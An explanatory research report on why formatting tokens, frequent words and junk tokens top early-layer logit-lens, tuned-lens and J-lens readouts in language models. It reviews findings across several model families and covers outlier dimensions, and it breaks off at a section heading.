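# Formatting Tokens and Placeholder Features in Language Model Internals: Why They Appear and Whether They Mislead Interpretability Research

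## What does it mean for a formatting token to dominate an intermediate prediction?

A language model predicts the next word by passing text through several dozen layers, each of which revises an internal state, and then scoring every possible next word. Each intermediate state is a list of up to several thousand numbers that people can't interpret directly. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have developed methods called lenses that translate these states into ranked lists of words.

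Many of the lists make sense, but in others the top entry is a line break, an HTML tag, a chat-format marker, a common word like "the", or a string that looks like a username. The translation may have failed at that layer, or the state may actually relate to line breaks or web pages, and the model may even depend on it. The ranked list looks the same in every case, so interpreting the top entry requires knowing how the list is produced.

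### From text to scores

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, pieces of words, punctuation and spaces. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of rules. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model has a separate learned vector for every vocabulary item, so the same letters cut differently can lead to a different answer. In *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model that received "fortawesome" as a single token described a fort-building game. When a space after "fort" split the string into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described an icon library.

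The token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer adds its own output to it:

h_next = h + F(h)

Here h is the state before the layer and F(h) is the layer's contribution. Part of the contribution comes from attention, which brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. The rest comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. In the largest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 1,600 entries at each position, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

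The final normalisation and the unembedding turn the last layer's state into a prediction. The normalisation divides the state vector z by its root-mean-square size r(z) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes this as N(z) = Γz / r(z), where Γ contains the gains. The unembedding is a matrix, W_U, with one row for each vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

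Odd top tokens come from the same arithmetic as any others. Dividing by r(z) scales all the logits by the same factor, so it changes how peaked the distribution is but not the order of the tokens. A token ranks first when its row has the largest inner product with the vector, which depends on the row's length as well as how closely its direction matches the vector's. Softmax has no entry for "none of these", so even a random vector produces a ranked list with a token at the top.

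### Three lenses

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, took the model's own last step and applied it to the middle of the network. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

At the last layer, the formula gives the model's output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that the two match on every prompt it uses. At earlier layers, the formula relies on the assumption that the intermediate vector h is already in the coordinates of the output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the true logits as a function of h plus everything that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction that would result if the remaining layers did nothing.

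Researchers usually display the results as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell shows the top-ranked token, shaded by its probability or logit. Because a model predicts a next token at every position, each position has its own sequence of guesses across the layers. In nostalgebraist's grids for GPT-2, the guess after "GPT-3, an aut" changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive" as the layers progressed. The earliest layers sometimes gave a simple guess and sometimes nonsense such as "Garland".

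When a formatting token dominates, the same newline or tag fills cell after cell, even at positions whose actual next words have nothing in common. Each cell shows only the top-ranked token out of fifty thousand or more, so it looks the same whether the model's eventual answer ranks second or forty-thousandth. For this reason, nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the eventual answer. By the middle layers, that answer was often near the top even where it was not yet first.

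The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies the logit lens to Ah + b, where the matrix A and constant vector b form an affine map learned for each layer. Each map is trained to make the decoded distribution match the model's final output as closely as possible.

The newest lens of the three relies on cause and effect. Change the residual stream very slightly at one layer and one position, and the final-layer states at that position and at later ones shift in response. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response to first order. It varies with the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average it over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. That gives one matrix per layer ℓ:

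J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the state by this matrix and then proceeds as before:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. J_ℓ is the identity at the last layer, so the two lenses coincide there. Gurnee and colleagues find that they agree closely over the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones.

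Because of the averaging, a top-ranked J-lens token covers later positions as well as the current one, and many contexts besides the current one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) therefore describes the top J-lens tokens as what a state tends to make the model output across contexts, which may differ from what the model will output in this one. The term "intermediate prediction" fits logit-lens and tuned-lens readouts but describes J-lens readouts rather loosely.

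*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to the same computation in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The prompt is a sentence about the animal that spins webs, cut off after "has". In the lower plotted layers, the logit lens returned continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", with "spider" and "legs" visible only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top token from layer 22 to layer 24. Both lenses were applied to the same states, so the top token depends on the lens as well as the state.

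The J-lens itself varies between studies. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fitted theirs on 300 short passages instead of a thousand prompts. They also point out that the reference code sums over later positions, where the published formula averages, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because these have atypical statistics and act as attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning). *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the publicly hosted one came from the base model. The readouts can also be unreliable. Gurnee and colleagues call those from roughly the first third of the layers noisy and largely uninterpretable, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts many false positives, some from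 errors in the method and some from users misinterpreting it.

### Which tokens count as formatting tokens

Writers on this subject tend to lump the uninformative top tokens together. There are at least five classes, and they rest on different criteria.

| Class | What puts a token in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special token | The vocabulary reserves it for control | The marker for the beginning of a text |
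| Template token | A chat or prompt template inserted it around the user's text | The word "Assistant" in front of a reply |
| Formatting token | It lays out text | A newline |
| Very frequent token | It has a high count in ordinary text | "the" |
| Under-trained token | Training data rarely or never contained it | " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the model GPT-J |

One token can belong to several classes. A newline lays out text, occurs very often, and is also inserted by chat templates. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched the vocabularies of a wide range of models for under-trained tokens and found many special tokens that never appeared in training text. It also found that the Gemma and Yi models have special tokens for HTML tags, so a tag at the top of a list of predictions may be both a special token and a formatting token. Tokens also can't be classified by appearance alone.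 Some mask tokens, which one would expect to be wholly untrained, had evidently occurred in training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention them in plain text.

Whether a token belongs to a category can also depend on the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo attribute GPT-J's larger number of under-trained tokens to training data that differs more from the text used to build the tokenizer. Similarly, whether a token is frequent depends on the reference text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens in English Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text. Those ten also dominate the early-layer readouts in the study.

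The term "glitch token" needs care because some papers use it as a synonym for "under-trained token" and others define it by behaviour. Land and Bartolo pick candidates from the model's weights, then check whether the model can produce them when a prompt calls for repetition. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B this way. Tang and colleagues count any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or give the length of in characters, and they find 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap surely comes from the definitions, since a model can miscount the letters of a word that appeared millions of times in its training data.

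Two other terms, "attractor token" and "placeholder feature", have no settled technical meaning, so this report uses working definitions. An attractor token is one that ranks at or near the top of a lens's output for many unrelated inputs. This does not imply that anything in the model moves towards the token, as a system approaches an attractor over time in dynamical systems. A placeholder feature is a direction in the model's internal states, or a single unit, that is active on many inputs without evident meaning. The definition leaves open whether the feature has a function.

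An attractor token, which is an entry in the lens's list of top tokens, is easy to confuse with a placeholder feature, which is part of the model's internal state. A direction that is active everywhere will produce an attractor token if it aligns well with that token's row in W_U. But the same token could repeatedly rank first because of how the lens treats early layers, without any such direction, and an always-active direction may align with no particular token and never produce a recurring entry in the list.

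### Reading, holding and using

Suppose a newline is the top-ranked token at layer 12, in the middle of a sentence about chemistry. The weakest conclusion is that this lens decodes the state as a newline. The ranked list is enough to show this, because the claim is only about what the lens computes. A stronger conclusion is that the state contains information about newlines, for instance that the line will soon end. Supporting it requires showing that some method can recover the information across many inputs. The common choice is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict line ends from the state. An even stronger conclusion is that later layers use this information to produce the output. A probe can't show this, because the state may contain a lot of information that later layers don't use.

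A J-lens readout can omit information that the model appears to represent and use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next and asked it to predict the next word. The model produced one, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readouts over the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. On their interpretation, the model represents and uses the property under both questions, and only the readout differs. So a state that decodes to a newline may well contain other information that the model uses but the readout omits. The few J-lens directions that are strongly active at any one time account for no more than a tenth of the variance of the states, which leaves room for such information.

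Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation (the vector at one layer and position) requires changing the activation and measuring how the output changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another prompt. Ablation removes the activation, or a direction within it, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random other input.

Lincroft and colleagues give an example of patching in which a state's top-ranked token differs from the answer it causes the model to give. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 state at "Tower" has "France" as its top-ranked token and "Paris" as its third. When they moved that state into the same layer of a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Because the patch moved the whole vector, it doesn't show whether the part that reads as "France" contributed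 to the change.

Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, also described in *J-Space*, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to do so. The same direction determined the choice of author but wasn't needed to continue the text, so a claim that a model uses a newline direction is incomplete without the output it applies to.

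## In which models, layers and readouts has this been seen?

Researchers have reported uninformative top tokens in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Claude models, mostly in the early layers. The tokens are frequent words in some reports, fragments of code or markup in others, and names or word pieces with no visible connection to the text in a few. Most of these reports are based on a handful of prompts, so they are better evidence that the pattern occurs than of how common it is.

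### Early layers under the logit lens

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. It reports that the model's guesses were generally nonsense in some very early layers, then at least had the right part of speech, and then got better. Some of these phases were absent in some cases.

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to look mostly like the input and the late ones like the output. Instead, the early readouts almost never looked like the input, and nonsense was as common among them as plausible guesses. In many cases the input token still had a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257, so a state whose list opens with nonsense may score its own input token well above most of the vocabulary. The post doesn't count tokens such as "Garland", so it can't tell us whether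 the same few kept coming back.

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 blog post, applied the logit lens to the last position of "The capital of Germany is". After the first of the model's 32 layers, the top token was "nt", and a few of the early layers were not interpretable. Foreign words for "city" appeared by layer 11, and "Berlin" rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24.

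The post explains "nt" as the token that most often follows "is", because of the word "isn't". If so, "nt" looks like junk but is an ordinary guess based on the current word alone. But the post gives no counts to support this, and "nt" directly after "is" spells "isnt", without the apostrophe.

The logit lens is also easier to read in some models than in others. In a 2021 update, nostalgebraist tried models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that a modified decoding step made some of them much easier to interpret. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two other families of open models.

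### Frequent words under the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using published maps for each model. They cut off paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random word boundaries and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer as each model predicted the next token. They then counted these tokens in four groups, based on how often each token appears in Wikipedia.

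In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer and 33% at the last. They make up a quarter of the text, so they were still overrepresented at the last layer. The share of tokens outside the thousand most frequent rose from about 10% in the early layers to roughly 40% at the end. The other three models showed a similar trend.

When Pythia's first layer guessed one of the ten most common tokens, later layers changed the guess almost 80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues interpret these early guesses as statistical, since a very common token is the best guess available before attention has gathered much context.

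The correct token also reached the top rank much earlier when it was a function word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached it at around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Punctuation also reached it early. This is weaker evidence of early computation than it might seem, because a lens that always ranked "the" first would be right at layer 1 whenever the answer was "the".

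The logit lens gave the opposite result in the same study. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent, such as "Garland", dominated its early layers. Random choice from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce a token outside the top thousand 98% of the time, and Gupta and colleagues likewise suggest that rare tokens dominate because there are so many of them. Random choice can't explain the tuned lens's bias toward ten tokens.

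Line breaks hardly figure in this count because the researchers kept only single-line paragraphs, so no prompt contained a newline. Sorting by frequency also doesn't separate formatting tokens from words. Newlines do appear in two examples from the paper's appendix, in which Llama3-8B received classification and multiple-choice tasks with worked examples. In the sentiment classification prompt, a newline was the tuned lens's top prediction from layer 7 to layer 14, and "positive" had replaced it by layer 19. In the multiple-choice prompt, the lens's top predictions at layers 8 to 11 included newlines, underscores and asterisks. These are single prompts, but in both of them formatting tokens appeared well beyond the first few layers, and under a lens trained to match the model's output.

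### Code and markup in Gemma

The clearest published grid with code and markup comes from Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, which presents a viewer for reading and editing the residual stream. The model is Gemma-3-4B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers, and the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The grid shows the top J-lens token at the last four positions. Some of its layers look like this:

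| Layer | "state" | "containing" | "Dallas" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | u | dollar sign and opening bracket | Dallas | special token |
| 8 | government | special token | Dallas | special token |
| 9 | government | furthermore | Dallas | backslash |
| 15 | county | municipal… | Dallas | capitol |
| 20 | Illinois | Maryland | Dallas | city |
| 25 | of | Arizona | Dallas | Texas |
| 28 | Pennsylvania | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
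| 33 | of | the | comma | Austin |

The special token ranked first at "is" from layer 5 to layer 8. The grid cuts off its name after "start of", which fits Gemma's marker for the start of a chat turn. At "containing", the top token was `$[` in layers 1 and 2 and `${` in layer 10, both of which occur in program code. At "state", an HTML tag for bold text ranked first in layer 12, after "government" and "State" had appeared in lower layers. Nothing in the sentence suggests code, bold text or a new chat turn.

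At the "Dallas" position, by contrast, "Dallas" ranked first from layer 1 to layer 27, and "Texas" was among the top five from layer 6. Across the 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly, the right state entered the J-lens's top five at the city's position at a median of layer 7, while a state from another question never did. So the same lens can give a special token at one position and useful information at another, even at the same depth in the same prompt.

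Zahedi and colleagues saw the same contrast in other tasks. In prompts listing countries and their capitals, the J-lens ranked each country first or second at its own position from layer 1 on. In prompts that asked for antonyms, it decoded "comfortable" and "unfold" as closing HTML tags for bold text and headings through layer 12. "Comfortable" first entered the top five at its own position at layer 23. "Undue" and "rural" also decoded to formatting tokens at layer 12, but by layer 18 "undue" decoded to "undue" and "unduly", and "rural" to "countryside" and "farmland".

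In the antonym and translation tasks, the J-lens at layer 4 ranked the word itself only about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in the two tasks. The researchers attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which keeps only the effects a word has consistently. A country name has much the same effect everywhere, while "flat" has 24 senses and its effect depends on the context. Copying in the state of another word usually changed the answer, so the information about the word was still present.

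This would explain why ordinary words are missing from the top of the list, but not why HTML tags appear there instead. The correlations also come from one model and a narrow set of prompts, and the study doesn't report how many of its early-layer cells had formatting tokens on top.

### The noisy range of the J-lens

Gemma's early layers fit what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the first third of that model as noisy, based on three measurements. In those layers, the top J-lens tokens almost never matched the model's next-token prediction. The scores had an excess kurtosis near zero, so no small group of tokens scored far above the rest. The top token was no more likely to persist from one position to the next than in a shuffled comparison. All three measures rose at around 38% of the model's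 depth.

None of these measurements shows whether the same few tokens kept coming first. The persistence measure can't detect an attractor token, because a token that came first at every position would also do so in the shuffled comparison, and the difference would be zero. The paper does find that the J-lens directions for different tokens occupy only a small part of the available space in the early layers, which leaves the readouts fewer ways to vary.

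Even this range isn't uniformly noisy, since names become readable early in Claude as well as in Gemma. When Gurnee and colleagues placed country names in ordinary sentences, the names were absent from the top of the J-lens list in the very earliest layers but began to appear a few layers later, well before the 38% mark. When they blended two countries into one ambiguous input, neither appeared until about that mark.

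The researchers leave open whether early layers lack verbalizable content or the lens fails to decode it. Other researchers have mostly used the range as a practical guide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, places the informative layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth and reports that readouts in the last layers converge towards the model's output. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, takes its main readout at two-thirds of the depth in every model. It also tests the R-Lens, a variant of the J-lens whose developers report cleaner early readouts, and finds no improvement in the early layers for its task.

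### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

In an independent replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the other layer in the medium model, the two were nearly tied, with ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. The experimenter fitted the J-lens on 30 text sequences, then used 60 other prompts to compare how each lens ranked the token the model finally predicted.

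Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences changed little. In GPT-2 small, the median rank of the model's answer was 11,184 at the first layer and still 405 at the ninth. Under the logit lens, it had stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

Token frequency accounted for part of these ranks. Each token has a constant that both lenses add to its score whatever the input, and this constant tends to be larger for more frequent tokens (its correlation with log frequency is 0.66). Without it, the median rank of the answer at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. The same lens still ranked the answer higher at each of the 11 layers, but much of the logit lens's apparent success at the lowest layer had come from this constant favoring common tokens.

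Another variation produced clear attractor tokens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix, just nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top of the lists consisted of filler such as commas and spaces. The J-lens still outperformed the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. Commas are often the right answer, so a lens that ranks them highly can get good average ranks without decoding anything about the prompt.

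The replication used far fewer sequences than the thousand prompts in the original work, but that probably doesn't explain its results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that ten prompts worked almost as well in the original authors' tests. The choice of measure matters more. The logit lens is meant for ranking the model's next token, and the J-lens did badly at this in Claude's early layers too. But the J-lens also did worse on a test of tokens further ahead, which should have suited it. The models tested are very small by current standards, and poor ranks for the answer don't show which tokens came first in the unmodified lens.

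The review had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author and two collaborators fitted a J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and reproduced several of the original results, including those on multilingual text and typing errors. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model is less capable. The layers divided less cleanly into early, middle and late blocks than in Claude, with four or five overlapping bands, so the boundary at a third of the depth may not apply exactly to Qwen. Some odd-looking top tokens in Qwen seem meaningful, such as Chinese phrases for "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences.

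### One phenomenon or several?

Side by side, the observations differ in almost everything except depth.

| Model | Lens | Layers | Positions | Top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | Logit lens | Some very early layers | Various, in a few passages | Nonsense such as "Garland", or simple guesses |
| Llama-2-7B | Logit lens | First | "is", one prompt | "nt" |
| Pythia-6.9B | Tuned lens | First | Ends of Wikipedia excerpts | Ten most frequent tokens, over 75% of cases |
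| Llama3-8B | Tuned lens | 7 to 14 | One sentiment prompt | Newline |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | J-lens | Up to about 12 | Ordinary words, but not place names | Code fragments, HTML tags, a special token |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens | Roughly the first third | Ordinary text | Mostly uninterpretable |

Frequent words, rare junk and markup may well have separate causes. The best evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues' study, where the tuned lens ranked common tokens first and the logit lens ranked rare ones first. A single property of the states, such as a preference for common words, can't explain both lists unless one of the lenses distorts it. The Gemma grid suggests a further factor, because its results vary with the word even when the lens and layer are fixed. Unlike the other two groups, markup such as HTML tags and chat markers has a recognisable function, though one unrelated to the prompt.

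Only some of these tokens recur across enough unrelated inputs to count as attractor tokens. The frequent words in Pythia qualify, since "the" was the second most common top token in its early layers, and so do the filler tokens in the stripped-down GPT-2 lens. The HTML tags in Gemma are plausible candidates because they recur across several words and two kinds of prompt, but nobody has published a count. "Garland" and "nt" each come from a single example.

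No one appears to have made a systematic count across models either. Gupta and colleagues come closest, with four models and one main lens, but their newest model dates from 2024. A larger study could use Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, which offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of them a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A useful count would run the same texts through several models and lenses, and record for each layer how many different tokens rank first and which class they belong to. It would also need to separate names from other words, since the Gemma results suggest that the choice of test words alone could change the answer.

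## How much of the pattern does the readout itself produce?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens layer by layer on ordinary text. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses almost never rank the same token first, although they decode the same states. If an odd top token reflected a strong property of the state, at least two of the lenses should often agree on it. So the readouts probably produce much of the early-layer pattern.

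### A state with two numbers

Suppose that a model's states have only two entries. The first is 6 for every input. The second depends on the text, and for this input it is 2, so the state is (6, 2). The unembedding vector of an HTML tag is (1, 0), and that of a word describing the content is (0, 1.5). Normalisation doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the example leaves it out. The scores are:

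tag: 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 6

content word: 6 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3

If these are the only two tokens, softmax gives the tag a probability of 95%. The tag ranks first because its vector points along the entry that all inputs share. It is an attractor token because it would get the same 6 points from any text, and the content word can overtake it only when the second entry exceeds 4. This could be why "Dallas" stayed readable in the Gemma grid while "containing" decoded as code, though nobody seems to have tested it.

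Subtracting the shared part, (6, 0), leaves (0, 2). The tag now scores 0 and the content word still scores 3, so the ranking flips although the content hasn't changed.

The model's own later layers may do the same subtraction. Suppose they add −6 to the first entry on every input. The final state is then (0, 2), and the model outputs the content word. The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add, so it ranks the tag first. The J-lens makes the same mistake because the −6 doesn't depend on the earlier state and so drops out of the Jacobian.

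Layers may also store the same content in different places. Suppose that an earlier layer keeps the 2 in a third entry, which the unembedding vectors of both tokens ignore, and that later layers move it into the second. The earlier state is (6, 0, 2), and the readouts give these scores:

| Readout of (6, 0, 2) | Tag | Content word |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 6 | 0 |
| Logit lens after subtracting the shared part | 0 | 0 |
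| J-lens | 6 | 3 |
| J-lens after subtracting the shared part | 0 | 3 |
| Model's own output | 0 | 3 |

The readout matches the model's output only when the J-lens is combined with subtracting the shared part. The J-lens is needed to recover the content, and the subtraction is needed to remove the tag.

Subtraction also works less well when the large entry varies. If the first entry is 10 for this input and 2 for another, the average is still 6, and subtracting it leaves 4 for this input, so the tag scores 4 and the content word scores 3. A few entries that are very large and variable can therefore keep the same tokens near the top after subtraction.

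### Drift between layers

Belrose and colleagues documented these problems in 2023, when they introduced the tuned lens. To measure drift, they computed the covariance matrix of the states at each layer of Pythia-12B and compared these matrices between layers. From layer 4 onward, two entries of the state vectors varied so much that they dominated the comparison. When they removed those two, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one whose states the unembedding normally decodes.

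Drift of this kind affects decoding. The tuned-lens map for one layer of Pythia-12B worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, but the loss grew as the covariance matrices of the two layers became less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78).

They also tested whether the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens. For every token, they averaged the probability the lens gave it across a large sample of text, and did the same for the model's final output. If the lens were often wrong but not biased, its errors would cancel out and the averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly, the lens gave the tokens that the model favours in its output 16 to 32 times less average probability than the final layer did. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size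 of the other.

A bias this large undermines the usual interpretation of a logit-lens grid as a record of how the model's prediction changes across layers. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. With the logit lens, anyone who knew the bias could predict which tokens would, on average, lose probability by the last layer.

On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens failed in another way. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token. The state does contain the current word, so this is easier to explain than an unrelated HTML tag, but it isn't a plausible prediction of the next word. The logit lens can therefore fail on a model without producing junk tokens.

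These models are old by current standards, but newer ones drift too. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained lenses of the same form as the tuned lens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At layer 1 of the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual token first in a vocabulary of around 100,000 about 20% of the time. The logit lens almost never ranked it first until the last phase of processing, which takes up about a fifth of the layers on average.

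Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the predictive information is there from the start, in directions that don't line up with the unembedding. The 20% figure supports this claim about what the states contain, but it doesn't show that the model has already made a prediction at layer 1. An early state contains little beyond the current word, and a trained lens can itself learn which words tend to come next.

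### Outlier dimensions

Part of the shared offset has a function, at least at the end of the network. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier dimensions, which are entries of the last-layer vector that are extremely large for most inputs. They gave eight models the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded each model's next-token prediction. They counted an entry as an outlier dimension if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120 entries. Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which are even larger but appear only at particular tokens.

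The researchers then set the outlier dimensions to zero, or kept them and set everything else to zero. They measured accuracy and counted how many different tokens each model predicted across the passages:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, outliers removed | Different tokens, outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
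| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
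| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Removing the same number of random entries never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions clearly push the output towards a few common tokens. When only those dimensions were kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages and "a" for another 5,015, while Llama-3-8B mostly predicted "in", a comma or an opening bracket. When 36 random entries were kept instead, Pythia-12B still predicted more than 7,000 different tokens, so having few entries left doesn't fully explain the narrow range.

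The push toward frequent tokens hardly depends on the context. A logit is a sum over entries, so Macocco and colleagues could isolate the outlier dimensions' contribution. In passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", these 36 entries still added about 5 points to the logit of "the", as much as when "the" was the prediction. Adding 5 points to a token's logit multiplies its odds by nearly 150. "States" was still the prediction only because the other 5,084 entries raised its logit even more. The researchers describe the outlier dimensions as a constant term that favours frequent tokens, which the rest of the vector has to overcome whenever a rarer word fits better. The toy example has the same kind of offset, but here it is part of the model's prediction.

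The result doesn't hold for every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they seemed to favour, and removing them barely affected accuracy. Removing them from Stable LM 12B did a lot of damage but made the predictions less varied. Macocco and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that removing extreme dimensions from BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words, led it to predict more frequent words. They suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain the disagreement.

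The effect on a lens depends on where the large values come from. In Pythia-12B, one source is the final normalisation, which in this model also adds a constant to each entry. Of the 39 entries where that constant is unusually large, 20 are outlier dimensions. Every lens applies the final normalisation, so it adds this part of the preference for common words to the readout of every layer, whatever the state contains. The constant that made the logit lens look better than it should have in the GPT-2 replication appears to be of this kind.

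Another source is the last layer's feed-forward network, whose contribution is missing from earlier states. In Llama-3-8B it appears to be the only source of the three the researchers examined, so a logit lens on an early Llama layer would lack its boost to common words. When Macocco and colleagues removed the last layer's outlier dimensions, predictions shifted towards rarer tokens. Most of these dimensions aren't outliers in earlier layers, so a logit lens on an early layer may show rare tokens for the same reason.

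This may explain why Gupta and colleagues found rare tokens with the logit lens and common ones with the tuned lens on the same models. The logit lens omits most of the boost that later layers would give to common words. The tuned lens can supply that boost through its learned constant. When an early state contains little information about the final output, the closest match the tuned lens can produce is the model's average output, which is mostly common words. Both results could therefore arise even if the early states favour neither kind of token.

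Gurnee and colleagues found some direct support for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its learned constant alone, and its matrix had almost no effect. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. They conclude that the tuned lens's output doesn't depend on the input at these depths. That can't be quite true of every model, because such a lens would always rank the same token first, and the tuned lens's top token in Pythia-6.9B varied between common words and was sometimes a rarer one. The 20% success rate that Lombardo and colleagues measured at layer 1 also looks too high for a constant guess, since "the" and "a" together make up only 7.5% of the correct answers in Macocco and colleagues' passages.

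### Prediction hubs

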